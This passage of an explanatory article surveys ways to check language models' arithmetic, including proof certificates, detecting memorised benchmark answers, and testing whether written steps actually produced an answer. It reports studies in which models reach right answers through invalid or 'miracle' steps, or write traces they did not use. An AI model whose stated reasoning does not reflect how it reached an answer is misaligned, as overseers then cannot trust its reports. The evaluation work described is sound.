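The two divisions show that 18 is a common divisor. The first line shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 252·4 − 198·5 = 18. The checker needs both parts. A wrong answer of 6 divides both numbers, but it is not an integer combination of 252 and 198, since every such combination is a multiple of 18. A wrong answer of 36 is a combination, 252·8 − 198·10, but it does not divide 198.

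Pairs of numbers like 4 and −5 are called Bézout coefficients. Euclid's algorithm produces them along with the GCD if the solver keeps track of a few extra values. The GCD is also easy to find, so the certificate saves only a little work. It saves far more when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a factor of a very large number, which can be confirmed with a single division.

A certificate that passes proves the answer right, whereas casting out nines can only prove an answer wrong. A certificate can fail even when the answer is right, because the solver may have made a mistake in the proof.

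### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small networks to supply such certificates. They start from interactive proofs, an idea from the 1980s in which a prover answers a verifier's questions. In their version the verifier is an ordinary program that receives a problem and the model's answer, may put questions to the model, and then accepts or rejects. It must have two properties:

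- Completeness: for every problem, there is some prover that always gets the right answer accepted.
- Soundness: no prover, however powerful, can get a wrong answer accepted with probability greater than a small number s.

A model is β-Self-Proving if, on problems drawn at random from a stated collection, the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β. If the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, at least a share β − s of the model's answers must be right. The random-prime check with three draws has s = 0.009% and requires no proof from the model. The GCD certificate has s = 0.

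Unlike an accuracy figure, soundness applies to each problem separately, so a user can rely on any single answer whose proof the verifier accepts.

Amit and colleagues trained a network with 6.3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to compute the GCD of two numbers up to 10,000. Their verifier does two multiplications, one addition and two divisions. They compared four ways of training and tested each on 1,000 new pairs. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

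| Training | Right answers | Right and proved | Share of rejected answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% | 5% |
| Answers with proofs and worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 35% |

The network in the second row gave the right GCD almost every time but failed to prove it in nearly two cases out of five. A user who discarded every rejected answer would mostly be discarding correct ones. Even in the last row, about two-thirds of the rejected answers were right.

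In the third method, the network writes an answer and a proof, the verifier checks them, and training reinforces only the attempts that pass. This requires no example proofs, but the network must already succeed some of the time, or there is nothing to reinforce. It took four million training iterations, while the other methods took 100,000. Amit and colleagues report the gain inconsistently. Their table gives 78.3%, while their text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%.

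Worked steps helped most. Before each proof, the training examples showed the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, up to a fixed limit. At test time the verifier looked only at the final proof. One might suspect that the network had merely learned to carry out the algorithm for as many steps as it had been shown. In that case it could prove only those pairs that finish within the limit, which is 47% of pairs for a limit of three steps and 75% for five. At every limit they tried, the networks did better than this ceiling. That rules out the simplest explanation, though it doesn't show how the networks completed the longer cases. (An earlier version of the paper gives 96.7% for this method instead of 96.0%.)

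The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs, though for a problem that a short program solves perfectly. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that scaling it up is difficult. Each type of problem currently needs its own trained model, and their theorem that training on accepted proofs will succeed assumes a well-behaved optimization landscape, which real neural networks generally lack.

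They say the third method has since spread widely under the name of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers now use on full-size language models. The original and newer versions are similar in that both train a model on the results of a program's checks. But many of the programs used in the newer version compare an answer with a stored reference and don't require a proof. That works in training, where the developer has the references, but it leaves a user with no proof to check on a new problem.

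Other researchers train the verifier instead of writing it by hand, because nobody knows how to write an exact verifier for most tasks. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), working at the same time as Amit's team, argue in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that proof systems will scale best if the verifier learns how to question the prover. They tested this on a puzzle about graphs and on judging whether code meets its specification. A trained verifier can be hard to fool on the examples it has seen, but it has no guarantee like the three-line argument about 252 and 198, which covers every pair of numbers and every prover. For this reason, Hammond and Adam-Day would like to limit the verifier's worst-case error, but they can measure it only on a finite set of examples.

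The protocol in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* uses an exact verifier to check a proof that the agreed model's calculation produced a given output. It treats each layer of a transformer as arithmetic modulo a prime, and works backwards from a claim about the output to claims about earlier layers. The proof doesn't establish that the output is correct, so it will still pass if the model wrongly gives 6 as the GCD of 252 and 198, which is 18.

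## Right answers reached by invalid steps, recall or luck

A model that has to prove each answer gains nothing from a lucky guess. Most tests ask only for the answer, though, and a model can get that right through a false step, by chance or by recall, which here means remembering an answer from training instead of calculating it. (Recall is also the name of the statistic for how many right answers a checker accepts, which is unrelated.)

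### How often the steps are wrong

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early measurement of how often right answers come with mistakes in the steps. People read model-written solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and marked any mistake in the steps. The best previously published result was 14.0% of right answers with such a mistake, and the paper's best system reduced this to 3.4%.

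Two systems in one study got similar shares of final answers wrong, 14.8% and 16.6%, but differed much more in how often their right answers had faulty steps. The rate was 4.4% for the system trained on human-written solutions and 12.4% for the one trained on its own solutions, selected only for having the right answer. These rates are rough because the people marking the solutions often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if only mistakes that both markers found are counted, and rises to 22.8% if mistakes that either marker found are counted.

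Giving a model more attempts doesn't stop it from reaching right answers by invalid steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let models write up to 256 solutions to a problem and used a second model to help choose one. Accuracy generally rose with the number of solutions, whether it was measured by checking answers or by having people read the steps, but the gap between the two measures remained. Right answers contained invalid steps more often when the problem was harder or the model was not specialised in mathematics. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a tiny specialist, had invalid steps in a smaller share of its right answers than Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The readers could ignore minor slips, so these are not strict counts, and none of the models was designed to reason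 at length before answering.

Two of their examples involve modular arithmetic. One is a competition problem that ends by asking for the remainder when p + q is divided by 1,000. Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven steps with headings describing what it would do, did none of the calculation, and gave the correct answer, 245 (p + q is 20,426,245). In the other, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find the last digit of a tower of powers made of 24 copies of the number 24. It misread the tower as having only four copies but still answered correctly with 6, because both towers are even powers of 24 and so end in 6.

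A blind guess at a remainder modulo 1,000 is right one time in a thousand, but a model that writes hundreds of solutions has hundreds of chances. Researchers often count a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer, a measure called pass@N. If each attempt is an independent guess with probability q of being right, then

pass@N = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

A random guess at a remainder modulo 7 has a 1/7 chance of being right, and 16 independent guesses include a right one 91.5% of the time. For an AIME answer from 0 to 999, the chance is 1/1,000, and 1,024 guesses include a right one 64% of the time.

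*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained with rewards only for right answers. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 57.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, but only 26.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to accept the steps. Real models don't guess blindly, but blind guessing would score higher than 57.9%, so pass@1,024 alone is very weak evidence of ability.

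People also labelled a sample of solutions that reached right answers, taken from this model and a second one that Mang and colleagues had trained with rewards for sound steps. The table pools the solutions from both models.

| Problem set | Right answers read | With invalid steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 44 | 13.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 40.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45.3% |
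| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 52.5% |

These are small models working on competition problems, and many of the errors didn't change the result. Gemini was also stricter than the human judges. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they considered valid and accepted 9 of the 304 they considered invalid, so its strictness probably explains part of the fall from 57.9% to 26.7%.

### Six kinds of invalid solution

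Mang and colleagues took 170 problems from these four sets and four solutions to each by the model trained only on right answers. Four PhD students read the solutions and sorted the invalid ones with right answers into six categories. The table gives the counts, which total 131, and an invented modular arithmetic example of each category.

| Category | Count | Example | Why the answer is still right |
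|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | 100³ mod 6: 1³, 2³ and 3³ leave 1, 2 and 3, so n³ ≡ n for every n, and 100 leaves 4. Answer: 4 | The rule is true, but three cases don't prove it |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7: 3⁶ ≡ 1; 100 = 6·15 + 4; 3⁴ = 81 ≡ 4. Answer: 4 | The 15 should be 16, but the solution uses only the remainder, 4 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | 2¹⁰¹ mod 10: by Euler's theorem the exponent reduces by 4, so 2¹⁰¹ ≡ 2¹. Answer: 2 | The theorem doesn't apply, because 2 and 10 share a factor, but the cycle length is 4 anyway |
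| Unverified assumptions | 18 | How long is the cycle of powers of 3 mod 7? For a prime it is always one less than the modulus. Answer: 6 | The assumption holds for 3 but not for 2, whose cycle has length 3 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | 3¹² mod 7: 3·12 = 36 ≡ 1. Answer: 1 | Multiplying is wrong, but 3¹² also leaves 1 |
| Miracle steps | 21 | 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7: 100 = 7·14 + 2, so 3¹⁰⁰ ≡ 3² ≡ 2. Therefore the remainder is 4. Answer: 4 | Nothing in the working leads to 4 |

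A trace check for modular arithmetic can best handle the largest category, neglected preconditions. The grader can reject the example in the table by checking whether 2 and 10 have a common factor.

An error that would change an ordinary answer can also leave the remainder unchanged. Mang and colleagues tell the Gemini judge that a modulus is one of the things that can keep a mistake from changing the answer.

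Checking cases can be a complete proof in modular arithmetic. There are only six residues modulo 6, so checking n³ ≡ n (mod 6) for n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 proves it for every whole number. A grader should therefore check whether the cases cover every residue before calling the argument invalid.

A Miracle Step can occur in the middle of a solution as well as at the end. In an example from the judge's instructions, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. Unlike the bad arguments in the other five categories, this one doesn't lead to the right answer, so the answer must come from somewhere else. Mang and colleagues suspected recall.

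### Leading models on 32 chosen questions

Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions, with one attempt each, and people read all the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | With invalid steps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

These rates don't describe ordinary problems, because Mang and colleagues chose the questions to provoke the failure. On each of the 32 questions, the small Qwen model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always through an invalid solution. This selects questions where a shortcut reaches the answer and a full argument is hard to find. If one question in twenty on an ordinary exam were like this, and a model's right answers had invalid steps 14% of the time on those questions and 1% on the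 rest, its overall rate would be under 2%.

The samples are also small, so four out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 31%. The o4-mini figure may be too high, because the model's solutions were so brief that the readers sometimes couldn't tell whether it had skipped a necessary step.

On one of the questions, two models gave failing solutions that were close to valid. In a triangle of numbers, each row starts and ends with 1, and every other entry is 1 more than the sum of the two above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 listed values and found that a function U (presumably the last digit of a row's sum) has the same value for rows 21 and 1. They then claimed, without proof, that the values repeat.

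One match isn't enough to show that the last digits repeat. Rows 1 and 7 have the sums 1 and 121, which both end in 1, but rows 2 and 8 have the sums 2 and 248, so the last digits don't repeat every six rows. The missing argument is that the sum of row n is twice the sum of the row before, plus n − 2, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of n. Rows 1 and 21 have sums that end in 1, and their row numbers also end in 1, so the last digits repeat every 20 rows. The sum of row 2023 therefore ends in 5, like the sum of row 3.

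### Asking for the answer without the working

Recall is harder to spot than an invalid step, because a model can remember valid steps along with the answer. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words of a well-known benchmark problem. The model wrote the rest of the question word for word, then a complete set of steps and the right answer. A trace check would pass those steps, so detecting recall requires tests that change the question or the conditions.

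The simplest test for recall is to ask for the answer with no working. If a model that normally needs several steps for 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 gives 4 immediately, it may have memorized the answer, or it may have calculated it, since a network can do some arithmetic without writing anything down. The examiner needs to compare its scores on famous problems with its scores on fresh ones of similar difficulty, such as 5⁸³ mod 13, which is 8. Similar scores suggest calculation, and a large gap suggests recall. If the model produces hidden reasoning before it answers, the examiner has to switch that reasoning off, because an instruction to give just the answer may only shorten the visible text.

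In a more sensitive version, Mang and colleagues made the small Qwen model answer directly and used beam search, which tracks many probable answers instead of one, to list its 64 leading candidates. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the problem set. It included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps solutions, compared with 63% for the other kinds of invalid solution.

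They weighed four explanations for these figures:

- Easy problems: the model might not need written steps. They think this unlikely, because even with steps it solves fewer than 20% of the problems on the first attempt.
- Lucky guesses: a short list of possible answers would make guessing easy. But AIME answers run from 0 to 999, and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and intervals.
- Rough estimates: the model might use cues in the question to narrow the range. They argue that this should work much less well on OlympiadBench, and it doesn't.
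- Memorisation: the model met the questions with their answers in training. They consider this a significant contributor, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

The paper's examples are more consistent with rough estimation than the paper allows for. For a problem whose answer is 468, it prints 13 of the 64 candidates: 312, 208, 325, 1040, 338, 182, 156, 360, 390, 468, 910, 520 and 234. All but 360 are multiples of 13. Remembering 468 would not explain this pattern, but combining numbers from the question might.

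The 20-point gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. If the probe covered only the 21 Miracle Steps solutions and 110 others in the table above, the gap has a margin of error of about 18 points.

The 64-candidate version is useless for small moduli. A modulus of 7 allows only seven remainders, so the right one will almost always be on the list. With a modulus of 1,000, 64 random candidates include the right answer only 6.4% of the time, so a model can score well above chance. For a small modulus, the examiner should count only the model's top answer and compare the score with the rate expected from guessing.

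### Giving only part of the question

Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised benchmarks by showing them the first 60% of each problem and counting how often they wrote the remaining 40% exactly. The missing text cannot be calculated, so an exact match suggests that the model memorised the problem.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
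| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two sets at the bottom were new when Wu and colleagues ran the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also reached the right final answer on 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. Llama-3.1-8B, a general model of about the same size, scored 2.4% and 1.0%.

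Tests for recall that ask a model to complete a problem should not show too much of it. When shown 80% of each problem, Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly, presumably because competition questions tend to end in standard phrases. Short modular questions are unsuitable because their endings are also easy to guess. A model that continues "the remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by" with "7" may only be choosing a common number.

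A high completion rate proves that the model has memorised the text of a benchmark, so examiners can't treat its score on that benchmark as a measure of calculation. The model may still be able to solve the problems. Wu and colleagues note that the Qwen models also did well on the newer sets when they saw the whole question.

### Changing the numbers or the modulus

Another way to remove the help of memory is to keep the problem and change its numbers. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated this for word problems. Their program works in stages:

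1. A language model turns the problem into a formula, and a program confirms that the formula gives the original answer.
2. The model notes which numbers may change and what limits apply, such as "must be a whole number".
3. The model proposes new numbers, and a program calculates the new answer from the formula.
4. The model lists the exact words to replace, and a program makes the replacements and checks the result.

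In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the answer is 48 + 48/2 = 72. Changing the numbers to 30 friends and "a fifth as many" makes the answer 30 + 30/5 = 36. Replacing "half as many" with "5 clips" would also put a 5 in the problem, but it would change the meaning.

Barker and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma 4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B), starting from problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 12.16 to 25.82 percentage points, even though the researchers avoided large numbers. The drops were much smaller on MAWPS and MultiArith, which have shorter and more regular problems, and accuracy there mostly stayed near or above 98%.

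Recall may not explain the whole drop on GSM8K. A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong when asked again, so selecting problems that a model got right overstates its usual accuracy. Asking the original questions again would show how much of the drop comes from this selection. Some of the new problems may also be faulty, since a language model did much of the rewriting, and Barker and colleagues describe their checks as practical filters, not a proof. The high scores on the simpler sets suggest that faults are rare there, but GSM8K problems are longer, so they have more places for faults.

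Remapping is easier in modular arithmetic because a program can write the whole question, but the new numbers have to meet different constraints. For example, changing 3x ≡ 6 (mod 10) to 2x ≡ 6 (mod 10) increases the number of solutions from one to two. The new numbers must also give a different case after reduction, so replacing 3¹⁰⁰ with 10¹⁰⁶ modulo 7 doesn't work, because both reduce to 3⁴.

Wrong answers can also be evidence of recall. If a model has memorised that 3¹⁰⁰ leaves 4 modulo 7, it may also give 4 for 5¹⁰⁰, which leaves 2. One such answer is weak evidence, because a blind guess would be 4 one time in seven. If the modulus is 1,009, a wrong answer that matches the memorised one is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a few such answers are strong evidence of recall.

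Changing only the modulus tests something slightly different, because the base, the exponent and the surrounding text stay the same. The remainder of 3¹⁰⁰ is 4 modulo 7, 1 modulo 11, 3 modulo 13 and 13 modulo 17. A model that calculates has to find a new cycle each time, of length 6, 5, 3 and 16 respectively. The cycle length affects how much work the model has to do, so a lower score modulo 17 than modulo 13 is not by itself a sign of recall. Comparing moduli that need about the same number of steps is fairer.

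The examiner should also avoid relying on moduli that have digit shortcuts. A model can find a remainder modulo 2, 5 or 10 from the last digit and a remainder modulo 3 or 9 by adding the digits. Success on these moduli doesn't show that the model can reduce a number modulo 7 or 13.

### Using problems nobody has seen

Problems written after a model's training are the most direct protection against recall. Wu and colleagues built a generator called RandomCalculation for ordinary arithmetic. It starts from whole numbers from 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them, and joins these at random by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. They made 20 sets of 1,000 problems, with 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

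45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which is about 8586.00037. In their standard chat format, the Qwen2.5 models got gradually worse as the number of steps increased.

Wu and colleagues used the set to explain other researchers' report that Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the training rewards were random or wrong. They repeated the experiment on MATH-500 with a reward that was 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, whatever the model answered. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably and Llama-3.1-8B did not. Some of the gain occurred because the chat format used in the tests had lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, and training mostly recovered that loss.

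They then trained the same models on RandomCalculation problems with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, its performance stayed level or made small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems went from 5 steps to 10. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by making the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

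The experiment makes it hard to attribute the gains to general mathematical skill, which should have helped on the new problems too. But besides being older, MATH-500 has short exact answers, while RandomCalculation answers can be long decimals, for which the training gave partial credit when an answer was close. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have made a better controlled comparison.

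A modular version of RandomCalculation would avoid the decimals, because every answer is a single whole number. But it would need a modulus larger than 7, because problems modulo 7 reduce to few cases. Modulo 1,009, there are more than a million pairs of residues to multiply.

### Longer numbers: slips or a missing rule

Adding two 30-digit numbers takes the same rule as adding two 5-digit numbers, so an examiner can also test a model by lengthening the operands. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports that models were nearly perfect on additions within the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The paper also examines six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse.

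Longer sums offer more chances for error, so even people who know how to add make more mistakes with thirty digits than with five. To allow for this, Barman and colleagues expect a model that has the rule to get worse gradually, because of limits on things like memory, and a model that has only learned the patterns of its training range to fail suddenly.

If a model handles each digit correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an n-digit sum right with probability pⁿ. Its accuracy on 35 digits should then be its accuracy on 5 digits raised to the seventh power. The data for this calculation come from another experiment, in which Barman and colleagues gave models a rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every intermediate state. They set 100 sums of each length. The third column of the table is calculated from the formula.

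| Model | 5 digits | 35 digits, if errors are independent | 35 digits, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 48% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 25% | 0% |

With only 100 sums per length, 39% is consistent with ordinary slips at a constant rate, but Llama's result is not. Something other than a constant rate of slips must have gone wrong on the longer sums, though the cause can't be identified from the scores alone.

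A correct sum doesn't prove that a model followed the rule. At five digits, only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums came with a correct sequence of states. The model can't have memorised the others, since there are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers. It must have found them in some other way than the steps it wrote, perhaps by a rougher method in its weights or by adding correctly at the end after getting the states wrong.

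A third experiment tests separately whether a model can find the right formula and whether it can do the arithmetic. Barman and colleagues took 214 GSM8K problems, asked the model for a general formula for each, and then asked it to apply its own formula to a new story with new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of them. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary-sized numbers, but only 90 with much larger ones. The formulas had not changed, so the extra errors came from the arithmetic. Someone who saw only the final scores might have mistaken them for a sign that the model had memorized the original problems.

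Varying problem length alone can't identify recall, because longer problems both take more work and are less familiar. The examiner has to vary work and familiarity separately, for example by comparing a famous problem such as 2¹⁰⁰ mod 1,000 with an obscure one of the same size. Slips should affect both equally, while recall helps only with the famous one. The next table lists the expected patterns. The prediction that accuracy falls gradually or suddenly is from Barman and colleagues, and the others are inferred from how each cause would affect accuracy.

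| Observation | Slips | Missing rule | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | Accuracy falls gradually | Accuracy collapses past a certain length | Accuracy falls when the problem is unfamiliar, even if it is short |
| Famous and obscure problems of equal size | Similar scores | Similar scores | Much better on the famous ones |
| Same problem asked twenty times | Wrong answers vary, and the right one is often the commonest | The same kind of error nearly every time | The same answer nearly every time on famous problems |
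| Place of the first error | Scattered over the steps | Usually the same operation | Often none, or the steps don't lead to the answer |

A collapse can have other causes, which the examiner should rule out first. A model that reaches its output limit will also fail suddenly at a certain length, so the examiner should count cut-off responses separately. A change in how the model splits numbers into tokens may have a similar effect. Gradual decline isn't conclusive either, since a model with many rules that each cover a limited range could decline gradually as the rules stop applying one at a time.

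Barman and colleagues argue that no finite test can show that a model has learned a rule. Their argument comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined an operation called "quus" that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57 can't tell from their past answers whether they have been using addition or quus. A similar case in modular arithmetic is the false rule that the powers of 3 repeat every eight steps modulo 7, which gives the right answer for every exponent from 96 to 103.

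An examiner can still widen the range of the test, but it has to be very wide for the best current models. The three that Mohsenvand tested made no errors on sums of 100 digits or fewer.

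## Testing whether the written steps produced the answer

A model that has memorised 4 as the answer to 3¹⁰⁰ mod 7 can write a correct derivation of it, and a trace check will accept every line. The trace is valid, but it is faithful only if the model used those steps to reach its answer, and nobody can tell that by reading them. For instance, when Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal computation as it added two small numbers, they found a different method from the one the model described.

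A sound derivation is a good reason to expect the model to compute 5⁸³ mod 13 correctly as well, but only if the original answer came from the derivation rather than from memory.

### Changing one residue

The examiner can change a step and see whether the answer changes with it. The table shows a correct trace for the problem ((58·45 + 30)·6 + 17) mod 97, whose answer is 46, and two versions edited by a program. In one, the program changed one residue from 21 to 25. In the other, it changed only the wording of the same line.

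| Line | Original | Residue changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58·45 = 2,610 ≡ 88 | 58·45 = 2,610 ≡ 88 | 58·45 = 2,610 ≡ 88 |
| 2 | 88 + 30 = 118 ≡ 21 | 88 + 30 = 118 ≡ 25 | Adding 30 to 88 gives 118, which leaves 21 |
| 3 | 21·6 = 126 ≡ 29 | 25·6 = 150 ≡ 53 | 21·6 = 126 ≡ 29 |
| 4 | 29 + 17 = 46 | 53 + 17 = 70 | 29 + 17 = 46 |

In the altered versions, the model sees only lines 1 and 2 and has to write the rest itself. Lines 3 and 4 are the oracle's values, for scoring. The full procedure is:

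1. The model solves the problem, and the examiner keeps the trace whether the answer is right or wrong.
2. A program changes one intermediate residue and deletes everything after that line.
3. The oracle recomputes the answer from the changed residue.
4. The model continues from the changed line to a final answer.
5. The examiner repeats steps 2 and 4 with a control edit that changes only the wording.

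If the model answers 70 after the real edit and 46 after the control, it has responded to the value on line 2 and not merely to the disturbance. If it answers 46 both times, it didn't use the changed residue. It may have memorized the answer, solved the problem again from the question, or corrected line 2 because 118 doesn't leave a remainder of 25. Such corrections are desirable and don't show that the written steps are unused, so the examiner should read the continuation and count them separately. Any other answer probably comes from an error in the remaining arithmetic.

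A large modulus helps here too, because a random guess is less likely to match the new value. The program also has to discard edits that don't change the result. For example, changing a 3 to a 7 just before a multiplication by 3 leaves the result at 9 modulo 12.

The test also works on wrong traces. Suppose the model had written 87 on line 1 and ended with 40. After the program puts 25 on line 2, the earlier error no longer matters, and the correct continuation still ends in 70. For the control edit, the model should repeat its own answer, 40.

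### Copying the last number

*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) shows why deleting the later lines is essential. Liu studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K word problems, not modular ones. When the models worked freely, their final answer matched the last number in the trace 96% to 97% of the time. That alone proves little, since a trace normally ends with its result. So Liu took problems each model had solved, altered the trace, and had the model answer immediately after it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

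| What the model had in front of it | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, no steps | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, but a wrong number in place of the answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

Qwen and Llama repeated the planted wrong number more than 90% of the time, and Gemma did so 57.4% of the time. The steps contained useful information, because Qwen did much better with the shortened steps than with none. But Qwen used that information only when there was no final number to copy.

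Suppose an examiner changes 21 to 25 on line 2 and leaves "29 + 17 = 46" at the end. A small model will probably answer 46, and the examiner will conclude that it ignores its steps. Changing only the 46 on the last line to 70 will probably produce the answer 70, which looks like reliance on the steps but only requires copying one number. The edit should therefore leave at least one calculation to do. Larger models are less prone to copying, and those with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied a planted number in at most 30% of cases.

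### Working around an edited step

A stronger model can also avoid an edited step by going back to the question, which it can still see. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 open models and four tasks. None of the tasks uses modular arithmetic, but one is similar. The model receives a short Python function and an input, lists the value of each variable as the program runs, and then gives the output. The researchers changed one value in the list, computed the output that should follow, and asked the model again with the changed list.

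Qwen3-235B, the largest model, gave an output that agreed with its own list 74% of the time. It agreed with the list both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 60% and 43%. Somov and colleagues suggest that models that are better at code can work out the output directly from the function. (They switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so these models couldn't think at length before answering.)

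A model can also rely on the steps and still miss the new value because it gets the next calculation wrong. When the team had models pass the edited values to a program that computed the result, most of the gap disappeared. The calculation may have been the obstacle, but having to copy the values into the program also leaves a model little chance to answer from the question instead. In a modular test, the examiner can give the model the operation after the edited line as a separate problem, such as 25·6 + 17 mod 97, and see how often it gets that right.

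Models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one. The comparison isn't quite even, because repairs are possible only on problems where the model's own steps were wrong, and those problems are probably harder.

### Counting only the right answers

Researchers often run these tests only on problems that the model got right, which can distort the main result too. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how this selection affects the score. They generated arithmetic problems as graphs, in which each result feeds into later operations, and presented each problem in three versions: the original, one that replaced an intermediate step with a given value, such as "S3 = 12 (given)", and a control with a harmless edit. A program computed the right answer to each version.

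GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu AI, received 1,000 such problems. In the table, "followed the edit" means that the model gave the answer the program computed for the edited version.

| | Followed the edit | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

GLM-5.3 followed the edit in 299 of the 515 problems it had answered correctly, or 58.1%. The rate over all problems was 50.7%, so leaving out the problems it had got wrong raised the result by 7.4 percentage points.

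A short derivation gives the size of this gap for any test. Let C be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the model follows the edit and 0 if not. Writing E for the average over all problems, the score over all problems is E[A], and the score over the right answers is E[AC]/E[C]. So

gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C])/E[C] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1).

The numerator is the covariance of A and C, which is positive if the model tends to follow edits on the same problems it answers correctly. The gap is zero if A and C are unrelated or if every answer is right.

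Suppose an examiner has 100 traces. In 80 the answer is right, in 60 the model follows the edit, and 54 are in both groups. The score on right answers is 54/80 = 67.5%, compared with 60% overall. From the formula,

Cov(A, C) = 0.54 − 0.60·0.80 = 0.06, and 0.06/0.80 = 0.075,

which is the same 7.5 points. The 20 wrong answers account for the gap, because the model followed the edit in only 6 of them, or 30%.

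Difficulty is one likely reason A and C tend to occur together. Problems with more operations are harder to solve, and they leave the model more work to get right after an edit. In the GLM-5.3 results, differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest. The gap was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 2.4 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 1.6 for GLM-5.2. Those three runs had 100 to 300 problems each, and the last two gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

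It is less clear what "following the edit" measures in this study. The models solved the edited problem from the beginning instead of continuing a trace of their own, so it was just another arithmetic problem. GLM-5.3 got 51.5% of the originals and 50.7% of the edited versions right, and a model that can solve one version is more likely to solve the other. Some of the 7.4 points may therefore reflect ordinary ability rather than reliance on written steps. Ability can't fully explain every model's results, since Qwen3.8-max solved all 20 of its originals but only 12 of the edited versions. The formula holds whatever A records, because it is plain algebra.

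A score computed only on right answers is still valid, but it measures only how many of those answers depended on the steps. An examiner who reports it should label it that way and give the overall score beside it. In modular arithmetic there is no reason to leave out the wrong answers, since the oracle can recompute the result for those too.

### Measuring lost confidence

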